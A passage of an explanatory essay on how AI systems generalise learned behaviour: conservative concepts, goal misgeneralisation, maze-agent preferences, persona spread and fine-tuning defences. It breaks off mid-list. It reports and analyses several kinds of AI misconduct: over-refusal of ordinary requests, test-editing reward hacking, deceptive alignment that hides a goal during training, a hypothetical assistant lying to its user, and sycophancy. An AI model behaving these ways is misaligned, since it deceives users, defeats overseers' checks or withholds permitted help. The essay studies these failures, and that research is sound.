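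Yudkowsky asked whether this assumes a judge that the system could not tamper with and that would detect poisons its builders did not know about. Christiano replied that much depends on how powerful the judge has to be. If the judge examined only 1% of the burritos, it could use 50 times as many resources on each one as the system had used to make it, and total resource use would rise by only half. He expected a judge moderately more powerful than the system to be enough, but said that finding a strategy that lets such a judge succeed was probably the biggest open problem for his approach.

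A better judge helps in the second case, but it does not settle what the system should do in the first, where it has only the examples and no judge. Yudkowsky also worried that the disagreement might not be testable before mistakes became very harmful. A learner could seem to have the right concept because its tests resembled its training.

Christiano also proposed that the system could keep a range of hypotheses about what a burrito is and make the object most likely to be one, instead of the object that scores highest on a single rule. Yudkowsky replied that if the negative examples were stale burritos and the positive ones fresh, the system might still remove every trace of staleness and produce something far from any real burrito. But he accepted that a wide enough range of hypotheses, including "a burrito can't be too fresh", might amount to conservatism.

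### Keeping several hypotheses open

Taylor and colleagues similarly suggest that a conservative concept could consist of the cases that every plausible hypothesis includes. They connect this with "Knows What It Knows" learning, in which a system classifies a case only if all its remaining hypotheses agree, and otherwise asks a person. Each answer rules out some hypotheses, so the concept can grow. The system is guaranteed to ask only a limited number of questions, but efficient versions of the method existed only for simple sets of hypotheses that included the correct one.

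*Concept extrapolation*, developed by Stuart Armstrong, also keeps several hypotheses, but uses new situations to find out which ones are worth considering. In AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he gives the example of images that each show either a zero above a zero or a one above a one. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but a network could equally use the left-hand curve of one zero, or any of hundreds of other details. Later unlabelled images of a zero above a one would show that the upper and lower digits vary separately. These images show where the hypotheses need to differ, but not which digit the designers care about.

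The learner then has to act on more than one hypothesis. Armstrong suggests being conservative across them, for instance by adding the logarithms of the values they give each action. An action that is nearly worthless on one plausible hypothesis can then lose to one that is acceptable on all of them, even if its average value is higher. Suppose one action is worth 10 on the first hypothesis and 0.1 on the second, while another is worth 4 on both. The first action has the higher average, 5.05 against 4, but the second has the higher sum of logarithms, because its values multiply to 16 and the first action's multiply to 1.

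The conservative combination fails if two hypotheses are exact opposites. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, gave the example of someone who wants more money in the bank. Under one hypothesis they will always want this, and under another their preference will reverse when the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length. After that point, no outcome is good under both hypotheses. Armstrong replied that nothing in human preferences suggests such reversals, so the learner should give them little weight. This again relies on inductive bias, because the learner needs a reason to consider one hypothesis more plausible than another. Armstrong also called the conservative combination a placeholder for a better method.

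Armstrong regards asking a person to choose among the candidate hypotheses as a temporary measure that will not work for systems far more capable than people. He thinks the larger problem is making sure that the candidates include the right hypothesis.

### The ACE agent in CoinRun

Armstrong and colleagues tested the approach with ACE, their proprietary Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. The agent first trained on the usual CoinRun levels, where the coin is always at the right-hand end. It then moved mostly to the right through 50 levels with the coin in random places, and saved images from the first 50 time steps. These images had no labels, and the agent received no reward in the new levels.

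ACE compared the images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two hypotheses about the reward, which corresponded to going right and getting the coin. One version of the agent maximised the average of the two. For the other, a person looked at a picture of what each hypothesis favoured and picked the one that showed the intended goal, which gave the agent one bit of information. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in the new kind of level, using its own estimate of the chosen reward.

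The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 other levels with random coin positions. The simplest program they compared the agents with only moved or jumped to the right.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% |

The standard agent gained only 3.63 percentage points over the simplest program, perhaps because it was better at avoiding obstacles. ACE gained 16.20 points after the human choice. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the end wall with the coin behind it, whereas ACE turned back for the coin. This behaviour is better evidence of a changed goal than the scores, because ACE's extra practice in the new kind of level may also have raised its score.

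ACE still missed the coin in 28% of the levels. The researchers did not report how an agent trained on the true reward in such levels would score, so the results don't show how many of these failures came from a lack of skill. Because the method is proprietary, the paper also gives little detail about how ACE arrived at two hypotheses rather than hundreds.

Training on levels where the two goals require different behaviour makes a stronger assumption. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that their method needs a reliable reward in such levels, although a reward function may be wrong in these unusual cases. ACE replaces that reward with a single human choice. Both methods need access to situations where the goals require different behaviour, so neither can help if the first such situation arises after deployment.

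### The case for breadth

A system that has learned only to do what closely resembles its examples will often lack guidance in new situations. Developers cannot list every situation in which a model might deceive someone, and a model that had learned to be honest only in the listed ones would be unreliable in the rest. Training on high-stakes decisions covers more cases, but the argument for breadth is that a model should also behave well in situations its training did not cover.

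Anthropic found that training a model on material similar to a test can make misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. Such training lowered the measured rate of agentic misalignment (harmful behaviour by a model carrying out a task) but did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits. Anthropic got better results with material very different from the tests, including documents about the principles it wants its Claude models to follow and fictional stories about AI systems behaving admirably. Its best methods taught the model to explain why some actions were better than others, or gave it a richer description of its intended character.

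In another experiment, Anthropic trained models on documents that set out different values, then fine-tuned them all on the same examples of preferences about cheese. When asked about other subjects, such as art and transport, each model gave answers in line with the values in its documents. If teaching the reason for a behaviour can determine how it generalises, developers can broaden the behaviour in a direction they choose. However, this was a toy case, and a preference for one kind of art is much easier to instil than honesty under pressure.

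### OpenAI's study of beneficial traits

OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive test of whether good behaviour spreads. The researchers chose 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and care about possible harm. A language model wrote realistic conversations that tested these traits in 12 domains, including health, law and engineering. In one conversation, a director wants brighter lights on 620 warehouse robots within 50 minutes, which would require a risky software update while most of the robots are working. Each conversation came with criteria for scoring the response.

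Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model on 95% standard reinforcement learning data and 5% trait data. The baseline started from the same point and used the same amount of computation, but trained only on standard data. On new conversations of the same kind, the model with trait data scored 0.607 and the baseline 0.406. It also did better on 44 of 53 tests that others had built independently, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points over all 53. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and 3 of the declines were statistically significant.

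A narrower experiment gives stronger evidence of broad generalisation. The researchers replaced the 5% with conversations about health alone and tested the model on other subjects. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests, 14 of them significantly, and did significantly worse on one. The largest reported gain was in avoiding reward hacking on impossible programming tasks, where its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400. On a test of general misalignment, the rise from 0.840 to 0.877 could easily have been due to chance (*p* = 0.27). In the reverse experiment, a model trained without conversations about health or science still improved on tests of health and mental health.

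The reward mattered more than the conversations. Of the 10 tests the researchers checked, 7 improved significantly with the original reward, but none did when the researchers used the same conversations and rewarded only general helpfulness and following instructions.

A model could get safer scores just by refusing more. The trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and its refusals in everyday conversations rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. When the researchers compared only questions that both models had answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, so refusals do not account for all of the improvement. However, the trained model also refused some requests from ordinary users only out of extra caution.

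The model might also have learned to recognise tests. Sixteen of the 53 tests used data from real conversations. The model improved on 14 of these, and its average gain across all 16 was 3.6 points. Based on the overall average, its gain on the other 37 was about 11.5 points. Part of the improvement may therefore appear only in artificial tests, though the two groups also covered different behaviours. Scores on a programming benchmark rose too, from 23.4% to 30.5%, which suggests that the training may have encouraged more careful work in general as well as better conduct.

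In a further experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. A general alignment score fell by 0.08 for the trained model and by 0.36 for a comparison model. But the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning of any kind might have had this protective effect. The researchers also warn that a method for making good traits durable could do the same for bad ones.

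It is less clear how far the traits form a single disposition. Across OpenAI's models, scores on different alignment tests had an average rank correlation of 0.107. That is more than chance would produce, but a model's result on one test only weakly predicts its result on another.

### Narrow permissions and broad prohibitions

The two aims are largely compatible because they mostly concern different kinds of breadth. Yudkowsky wants few outcomes to count as meeting a goal, whereas the beneficial-traits study tries to make a way of behaving appear in many situations. A system could be honest in every situation and still make burritos only in familiar ways. The aims do conflict when a trait is itself something to achieve. For example, a system that maximised human welfare under a broad idea of welfare would face the same problem as one that maximised smiles.

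Systems might combine the two aims by learning permissions narrowly and prohibitions broadly. This proposal still needs to be tested, since none of the experiments described here trained a system to generalise one kind of rule more broadly than the other.

The argument rests on the cost of mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that an action is allowed, and suppose that wrongly acting costs *c* times as much as wrongly holding back. The system should act only if

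*p* > *c*/(*c* + 1)

so when *c* is 100, it needs to be about 99% sure. A permission to delete temporary files would then cover only files that are almost certainly temporary. A prohibition on deleting backups would cover anything with more than about a 1% chance of being one. A single threshold makes the permission narrow and the prohibition broad, provided that the system has kept enough hypotheses to estimate *p* sensibly.

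People seem to interpret both permissions and prohibitions narrowly by default. In psychological experiments, participants who learned that mice may enter the red and yellow barns inferred that the green barn was forbidden, while those who learned that mice may not enter the red or yellow barns inferred that it was allowed. People are less inclined to assume that an unlisted action is allowed when it could do harm. A language model trained on human writing might pick up the same habits and need extra training to apply prohibitions to cases they don't list.

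The proposal has difficulties even in principle. Some rules, such as "Share records only with the patient", are both permissions and prohibitions. Duties, such as warning someone about a dangerous drug, are neither, and a system that holds back when unsure will neglect them. Broad prohibitions can also forbid every available action, including doing nothing, and they make a system less useful. One objection to conservatism in the Arbital discussion was that a cautious system would be at a significant disadvantage against one without such limits.

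A test could train pairs of models on the same actions, labelled as permitted for one model and prohibited for the other. Researchers would then test both models on actions increasingly unlike the training examples, counting harmful actions and needless refusals separately. They could repeat the test with the reason for each rule included in training, since a reason might help a model extend a prohibition to new harms without extending it to everything that looks similar. The proposal would have failed if broader prohibitions reduced harmful actions only by making the model refuse more of everything.

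## When a rule learned too broadly is also a wrong goal

A model that refuses too many requests has learned too broad a rule, but it may have only a habit of refusing and no wrong goal. The main views disagree about how to explain behaviour that spreads beyond its training context. On the simplicity view, a general rule for answering is enough to explain it. On the persona view, the spread shows that the model has taken on a character. On the reinforcement learning view, the spread can show that the model has a goal, such as reward-seeking.

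These descriptions lead to different predictions. Suppose a coding model has learned to delete any test that its program fails, and its developers then make the tests impossible to delete. A model with only a habit will keep trying to delete them, or give up. A model with the goal of passing will look for another way to pass, such as printing the expected answers. A model with a dishonest character may also lie in conversations that involve no tests.

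Shah and colleagues' definition of a goal does not separate these cases, because it depends only on what a system's behaviour achieves. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses a stricter definition. A system plans towards an internally represented goal if it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to outcomes it favours. PlaNet, an agent from 2018, has one learned part that predicts the results of a series of actions and another that estimates the reward. If the reward estimates are wrong, better predictions will make such an agent more competent at reaching the wrong outcome. It is unclear how far ordinary networks, which lack these separate parts, plan in this way.

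### Three tests

To separate a wrong goal from other failures, it helps to ask whether the feedback was correct, whether the system keeps the abilities that the intended goal requires, and whether one unintended goal explains the new behaviour. To answer the last question, Shah and colleagues look for a non-trivial task on which the system does nearly as well as possible. The task must be non-trivial because one could otherwise define the task as whatever the system does, and any behaviour would pass.

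| Case | Correct feedback? | Ability kept? | One unintended goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent that runs past the coin | Yes | Yes | Yes, going right |
| Agent that follows a misleading partner | Yes | Yes | Yes, staying with the partner |
| The same agent with its view upside down | Yes | No | No |
| Monster Gridworld agent trained on 25 steps | Yes | Yes | Only partly |
| Model that edits tests in order to pass them | No | Yes | Yes, passing the tests |
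| InstructGPT giving advice on theft | Unclear | Yes | Yes, giving informative answers |
| Emergent misalignment after bad medical advice | No | Yes | Doubtful |

CoinRun and reward hacking differ on the first question. The agent gets no reward for running past the coin, while the model that edits its tests gets full marks. Langosco and colleagues point out that a system with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly on the training reward in the new situation, whereas a system that exploits a faulty reward scores well on it. Developers can therefore distinguish the two by applying the original scoring to the new behaviour.

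Both kinds of failure can occur in one system. A model that learned to edit tests because a faulty grader rewarded it might try the same under a sound grader, which gives no reward for it. The model would then have learned a wrong goal from faulty feedback and applied it too broadly.

Accurate feedback can also produce a goal about the feedback itself. Ngo and colleagues describe a system that tries to maximise the number its supervisor records. While the system has no access to the record, it earns full reward from a perfectly accurate supervisor. If it later gains access and changes the number, the recorded reward will be high even though the behaviour deserves none. To detect this, someone would have to score the behaviour independently by the original criteria.

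InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, shows how hard the first question can be to answer for a real product. Asked how to steal from a grocery shop, it gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues speculate that its training included few harmful questions, so "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did. But OpenAI had told the raters who compared answers during training to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they may have preferred answers like this one. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that the raters had disagreed with one another. Without the original ratings, nobody can tell whether the model misgeneralised or did what its feedback rewarded.

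### Bad answers that leave several rules open

Emergent misalignment fails the feedback test because the training answers were bad. But like the CoinRun failure, it arises from data that fit more than one rule.

Whether the feedback was correct also depends on what the trainer wanted. Suppose a researcher wants a model that is bad only at medicine and trains it on bad medical answers. Those examples are correct for that purpose, so if the model also becomes bad at other subjects, it has overgeneralised from correct feedback. A developer who wants good answers on every subject, but unknowingly buys a flawed medical dataset and trains on it, has given the model wrong examples. The two could end up with identical models, but the developer should correct the medical answers, while the researcher needs to add good answers on other subjects.

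It is also doubtful that one goal explains the behaviour. GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code gives misaligned answers to only about 20% of ordinary questions, which is an odd record for a system whose goal is to do harm. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) offers a way to examine such cases. It divides a model's errors into bias, meaning the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, and variance, meaning randomness in what the model does:

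error = bias² + variance

Suppose we score a harmful answer as 1 and a harmless one as 0, and the model should always score 0. If it answers a question harmfully with probability *p*, the average squared error is *p*. Bias contributes *p*² of this and variance *p*(1 − *p*), so the share due to bias is *p*. Bias therefore accounts for a fifth of the error in a model that has a 20% chance of answering each question harmfully, but all of the error in a model that always answers the same fifth of the questions harmfully and never the others. Both models have a 20% rate of harmful answers, so researchers have to ask each question many times to tell them apart.

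### What maze agents prefer

In May 2026, Brown and Young published a more systematic study of whether unfamiliar situations bring out stable preferences. Their agents moved through random 8-by-8 mazes towards an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step, and each episode lasted at most 200 steps. There were 12 possible goal objects, combining three colours (black, red or blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus or ring).

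Brown and Young trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, one copy on each of the 8 red or black objects. They left out blue objects in this second stage because red and blue each occupy one colour channel, so the results for blue should mirror those for red. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, for a total of 108 in the main analysis.

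Each test put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if either. Adding green and two new shapes brought the total to 24 objects, or 276 pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with every pair. The agents had never had to choose between rewarded objects in training, so their choices could have been erratic.

To check this, the researchers gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system from chess. The difference between two scores determines the odds that the agent will choose one object over the other. For example, if an agent prefers A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1, it should prefer A to C by 6 to 1. No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the rest. This figure excludes near-ties and is an average over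 almost 300 agents, including some that Brown and Young trained with a distracting second object in the maze.

The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences that nobody had trained directly. This does not show that they planned towards a goal in Ngo and colleagues' sense, because an agent that habitually moves towards whatever most strongly activates its object detector would also produce a consistent ranking.

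### Early goals that persist

Many of the preferences were overgeneralisations. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses of any colour to red objects of other shapes, so it had largely dropped the colour condition. An agent trained on red diamonds dropped the shape condition instead, with a strong preference for red objects and only a weak one for diamonds.

An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds after the second stage, although neither was rewarded in that stage. The second-stage mazes contained no blue diamonds, so a preference for them never reduced the agent's reward, and there was little in training to remove that preference.

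When the two goals shared a feature, the first stage of training changed what the agent learned in the second. An agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses came to value red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did. The agent trained on both could already find the new goal by its colour, so it had less need to learn the shape. For such pairs of goals, reversing the order of training could considerably change the agent's final preferences.

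These agents don't fit the one-goal test neatly. The agent that prefers blue objects, diamonds and crosses ranks objects consistently, but no short description of a single goal covers that ranking.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young also built a method, called *latent policy gradients*, that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. It replaces the agent's network of 4.8 million parameters with 10 hidden, or "latent", numbers, one for each colour and shape, and simulates how training would change them. An object's value *v* is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. The probability that the agent goes for a single object, instead of reaching nothing, is

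e^*v*/(1 + e^*v*)

Simulated training raises the value of the goal object until it reaches a ceiling, which was about 1.43 for these agents. The colour and the shape share the increase according to their strength, which reflects how quickly the network learns to value each feature. In a simplified version, each of the two features gains

(1.43 − *v*) × its own strength/(combined strength of both features)

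The fitted strengths were about 8.9 for crosses, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. The table shows what the simplified version predicts if every value starts at zero.

| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.48 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Red diamond | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

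The formula reproduces the main findings. The first agent mostly values crosses and the second mostly values red. In the third row, red already supplies 0.81 of the 1.43 when the second stage begins, so the cross can gain little. In the last row, the old and new goals have nothing in common, so the blue diamond keeps its full value of 1.43, the same as the red cross.

The full version of latent policy gradients starts with slightly negative feature values and lets training on one feature affect the value of others. It uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. Its average prediction error, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for treating all outcomes as equally likely. Fitting every feature's value to each agent's own choices gave 0.125, the lowest error possible for any method that adds up feature values. The method therefore achieved 89% of the possible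 reduction in error without using the individual agent's choices. It predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases, or 79.0% when the calculation left out episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

The method also worked on agents with two stages of training when its numbers were fitted only to agents with one. Its error was 0.185, about half that of the equal-odds guess. A version that used only the last stage did clearly worse than the full method, with an error of 0.204 on the whole dataset, which is good evidence that early goals matter. A version given both goals but not their order did almost as well as the full method, at 0.153, so the order of training explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

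The study covers one type of network in one kind of maze, and Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, varying only the seed, and just one of the capable agents strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A method that uses only the training history would make the same prediction for all 512.

### Why shape won in one maze and colour in another

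On average, shape influenced Brown and Young's agents more than colour did. But in Langosco and colleagues' maze, agents trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line.

One possible reason is that Langosco and colleagues' agents could barely see the shapes. Their images were 64 by 64 pixels, so each cell of the largest mazes, which were 25 cells wide, was less than three pixels across. Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed that shrinking the images to this size made the lines invisible about half the time, but the gems only about 20% of the time. Brown and Young drew each cell with 16 by 16 pixels.

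But visibility cannot be the whole explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects and used only 5-by-5 mazes, which made each cell about 13 pixels wide. Most of their agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Colour may also have mattered, because the gem matched the original goal in both the red and green channels, while the red line matched it in only one. The random background textures affected the choice as well, since the results for red and green lines became much more alike when they replaced the textures with plain black.

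The two findings may not conflict. Brown and Young's result is an average over many objects, and for some of them the agents followed colour rather than shape, as the agent trained on red diamonds did. The shape of a thin diagonal line might be a weak cue, like that of the diamond. Langosco and colleagues tested one goal against one pair of alternatives, which cannot show whether agents usually follow colour or shape. Training agents on a yellow line in Brown and Young's mazes would help to separate these explanations.

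### Goals that reach far in time and scale

A preference for crosses in a small maze does little harm, however broadly it applies. Ngo and colleagues worry about *broadly scoped* goals, which apply to long periods, large scales, many kinds of task or unprecedented situations. In the 2024 conference version of their paper, they define these more simply as goals that apply in a wide range of contexts. But a goal can apply in many contexts without reaching far into the future, and the two kinds of breadth carry different risks.

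The small Qwen model that learned to choose option A did so in biology, in logic and in a question about killing people. Its behaviour covers many contexts, but each choice is complete once the model has answered, so money, influence or survival would not help it choose A. A system whose goal is to maximise one warehouse's stock over the next twenty years acts in only one context, but it has a reason to prevent anyone from replacing it, because a replacement might manage the stock differently.

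Ngo and colleagues base this part of their argument on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal. A robot that fetches coffee has a reason to survive only until it has delivered the coffee. If a system's goal covers decades, survival, resources and influence are useful to it for that whole time.

A long time horizon can also help a wrong goal survive training. A system that cares only about the present step acts on its wrong goal straight away, and training corrects it. But if the system cares about the distant future and understands that it is in training, it can behave well until deployment so that training doesn't change its goal. Ngo and colleagues call this *deceptive alignment*.

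A simple calculation shows how far ahead the system has to look. Suppose acting on the wrong goal is worth 1 unit to the system at each step. If it does so in training, it gains 1 unit once, before training removes the behaviour. If it waits *T* steps until deployment, it can gain 1 unit at every step from then on. Let the system value something *t* steps ahead at γ^*t* of its present worth. Waiting is then better if

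γ^*T*/(1 − γ) > 1

This requires γ to be above about 0.84 with 10 steps of training left, and above about 0.995 with 1,000 steps left. Good behaviour throughout a long training run could therefore hide a wrong goal only in a system that gives heavy weight to the distant future.

### Whether limited training leads to such goals

Ngo and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI systems to learn goals that apply across many situations and over long periods. Capable systems rely on general concepts, which still apply outside training. InstructGPT learned to follow instructions in English and then also followed them in French. People extend their goals too. Someone who grew up wanting the approval of neighbours may later seek the approval of millions of strangers, or of future generations. Simplicity could also favour broad goals, since "follow instructions" is shorter than "follow instructions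 up to a particular time step". Developers may also train systems on long projects, such as scientific research or running a company.

The reply is that limited training does not force a system to acquire a broadly scoped goal. If every training task ends within an hour, "do well at this task" and "do well at this task and gain influence for later ones" can receive identical rewards. Which goal the system learns then depends on its inductive bias, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the concept of goal misgeneralisation is not enough to predict the result. Ngo and colleagues assume for the rest of their argument that capable systems will learn some broadly scoped goals, but they also accept that training might produce a wrong goal with narrow exceptions for the cases in which it would lose reward.

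Their evidence supports breadth of context better than breadth of time. A network that follows instructions in French as well as English is no more far-sighted than one that follows them only in English. Some networks can solve longer problems than those they were trained on, but this shows that they can work for longer, not that they have goals about what happens after the work ends. The simplicity argument is also weaker for time than for subject matter. Restricting a rule to medical questions adds a condition, but a network that has only ever estimated the results of the present task needs no added condition to ignore later results, and would have to learn something new to take them into account.

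Direct training on long projects is harder to dismiss as a source of long-term goals, because a system that runs a company for a year has to value results many months away. But it might still not value anything after the year ends. Brown and Young's experiments can't show whether it would, because their episodes lasted at most 200 steps and the tests gave the agents nothing to gain beyond that.

### Whether "misgeneralisation" is the right word

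Some critics object to the term "goal misgeneralisation" because the system makes no error by its own standard. An agent that learned to go right and keeps going right is following its rule correctly. Similarly, people who use contraception are not misapplying a goal of having as many descendants as possible, because they never had that goal.

The critics add that the word "misgeneralisation" covers two different problems. Suppose a system seems to make people happy throughout training. It might have a single, slightly wrong concept of happiness that also counts people kept on opioids. Or it might have several unrelated goals that happened to produce happy people during training. Developers would have to correct the first system's concept in unusual cases, whereas they would have to replace the second system's mixture of goals with a single goal. The maze agents that still valued the features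 of an earlier goal are closer to the second system. The first might not count as misgeneralisation at all, because if the training reward would also score drugged people as happy, the fault lies in the reward.

Defenders reply that programmers routinely say their software did the wrong thing when it did exactly what the code specified. They mean it did something they didn't intend, and the "mis-" in "misgeneralisation" can be read the same way. The term then describes the agent's behaviour, which fitted "get the coin" in training but not in the new levels. One proposed alternative, "malgeneralisation", doesn't imply a mistake but could suggest that the system is malicious.

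The defence works as long as people remember whose standard they are applying. "Overgeneralisation" depends on an intended rule in the same way. The word "misgeneralisation" is dangerous in practice because it suggests a lack of skill, which a more capable system would overcome. Shah and colleagues' hypothetical example of a scheduling assistant shows why more capability might not fix the problem. Before the pandemic, the assistant learns to book restaurant tables whenever Alice wants to see her friends. During the pandemic, she asks for a video call. The assistant tries to talk her into a restaurant meal anyway, and falsely tells her that vaccinated people cannot catch COVID. Better knowledge of Alice's preferences would not help, because the assistant already knows that she wants a video call.

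## How far breadth can be predicted and controlled

Making a system more capable may not correct a wrong goal, so developers need other ways to predict and change how far a learned behaviour spreads. The main views differ on how regular that spread should be. If simplicity or a shared persona determines breadth, similar training data should make behaviour spread across subjects in similar ways, but if behaviour attaches to whatever cues happen to mark the training data, the spread could vary from one dataset to the next.

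Experts have not been good at predicting unaided how broadly a system will generalise. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey did not predict emergent misalignment. Latent policy gradients predict what maze agents will prefer, but only among colours and shapes that the researchers listed beforehand. A method is much more useful if developers don't have to know in advance which generalisation they need to prevent.

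### A line that connects two domains

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regular pattern in five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: two Qwen2.5 models, Llama 3, OLMo 3 and Falcon Mamba. They fine-tuned the models on examples of two personas. For the unsafe persona, which gives dangerous advice, the training examples covered either medicine or extreme sports, and the tests covered both of these as well as cooking, cybersecurity, DIY and social advice. For the sycophantic persona, which agrees with users' false claims, the training examples covered either legal or medical questions, and the tests also covered finance, security and sport.

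Let *p*_in be the share of answers that show the persona in the training domain, and *p*_out the share in another domain. The two are related by

Φ⁻¹(*p*_out) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(*p*_in)

where Φ⁻¹, the probit function, converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 98% into 2. The slope β measures how quickly the behaviour grows in the other domain as it grows in the training domain, and α sets the starting level.

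Suppose a developer has trained several models on unsafe medical advice and found a slope of 0.6 for DIY advice, which is close to the measured value, and an α of −0.5, which is invented for this example. A new model gives unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions, which corresponds to a value of 1 in the formula. The formula then gives −0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.1, which corresponds to 54%. So before asking the model any DIY questions, the developer can expect about that share of its DIY answers to be unsafe.

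In each of the 14 pairs of domains in the main analysis, a single line fitted to all five models accounted for at least 90% of the variation. Mukherjee and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which they fitted the line to four models and predicted the fifth. A score of 1 meant a perfect prediction, and 0 meant one no better than guessing the fifth model's own average every time. The median score was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice, and 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice scored below zero. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both personas. OLMo 3 sometimes differed greatly from the other models. After training on extreme sports, its slope for medical advice was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the others.

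The unsafe rates also depend on a broad standard for "unsafe". The main judge, a Qwen model, labelled 25.4% of a large sample of answers unsafe, but only 4.3% of the same answers were unsafe under the standard from the original work on emergent misalignment. The slopes were similar under both standards, but most of the unsafe behaviour was dangerous advice rather than open malice.

To fit a line, a developer must already have measured the behaviour in both domains in earlier models. The formula therefore cannot predict how much a behaviour will spread to cybersecurity, for example, unless someone has tested those models on cybersecurity.

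### Settings that change how much a model learns

Developers often try to limit unwanted generalisation by adjusting training settings. Mukherjee and colleagues varied the learning rate over six orders of magnitude. They also varied weight decay, the amount of data, the number of passes through it, and the rank of LoRA updates, which limits how complex the changes to the weights can be. Changing these settings moved models along the line but barely changed its slope. In the larger Qwen model, the slopes for LoRA and ordinary fine-tuning differed by at most 0.13 in any domain, as did the slopes for different amounts of weight decay.

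A lower learning rate thus reduces unsafe DIY advice mainly because the model learns less unsafe medical advice. This is probably because all these settings leave every layer free to change, so they affect how much the model changes more than how it changes. Zhang and colleagues tried 29 learning schedules without finding a narrow solution, which fits this explanation.

The result for weight decay is limited evidence, because the penalty could barely change the weights. A baseline run has only 128 training steps, so at a learning rate of 0.0001 the strongest setting would shrink the weights by at most about 0.1%. Mukherjee and colleagues also used only one optimiser, AdamW, and other research has found that emergent misalignment varies with the optimiser.

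### Training only the later layers

Changing which layers can learn did change the slope for unsafe advice. Mukherjee and colleagues trained three consecutive layers at a time and froze the rest. Training the last three layers gave a lower slope than training the first three in all 10 pairs of domains, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model. For the pair of medical and DIY advice, the slope was 0.37 when the last three layers were trained and 0.63 when the first three were. The table shows what these slopes would mean if α were −0.5 in both cases.

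| Unsafe medical answers | Unsafe DIY answers, first three layers | Unsafe DIY answers, last three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 13% | 19% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 84% | 55% | 45% |
| 98% | 78% | 60% |

In this example, the lower slope helps only once the model has learned the behaviour well. Mukherjee and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared pairs of real runs that had almost the same unsafe rate in the training domain. Across all 1,450 comparisons, training the last layers lowered the unsafe rate in other domains by a median of 2 percentage points. Where both runs were unsafe at least half the time in the training domain, the median reduction was 28 points.

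Nobody knows why depth matters. A change in an early layer passes through every later one, so it may affect answers on many subjects, but this is only a guess. Another idea is that the features responsible for broad behaviour sit at particular depths. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by adding an "unsafe" direction to the model's activations without any training. The effect was strongest in the middle layers and did not decline steadily with depth, so where a trait is easiest to bring out does not explain where training generalises most broadly.

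For sycophancy, by contrast, the slope was about 1 and α was about 0 whether the first or the last layers learned, so a model that agrees with 84% of false legal claims will agree with about 84% of false financial ones. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sycophancy generalises so easily that every domain acts like the training domain. The wording of the prompts may also contribute. In the paper's examples from both training domains, a user gives a name and then states a belief. If the model learned to agree whenever it sees that pattern, changing the subject would make no difference, and sycophancy might spread less in a test with differently worded prompts.

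To use this method, a developer trains only the later layers and does not need to know where a behaviour would spread. But it limits useful generalisation as well as harmful generalisation. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, training only the later layers again gave lower slopes, this time for reading skill in new domains and languages.

### Defences during fine-tuning

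A company that lets customers fine-tune its models can't know what every dataset will teach. It needs a defence that it can apply to all of them without spoiling the harmless ones. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared four kinds of defence, and added inoculation prompting in the final version for the ICML 2026 conference:

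- A *KL penalty* discourages the model from changing its predictions on the training data. Persona-preserving regularisation, by contrast, applies such a penalty only under the default prompt.
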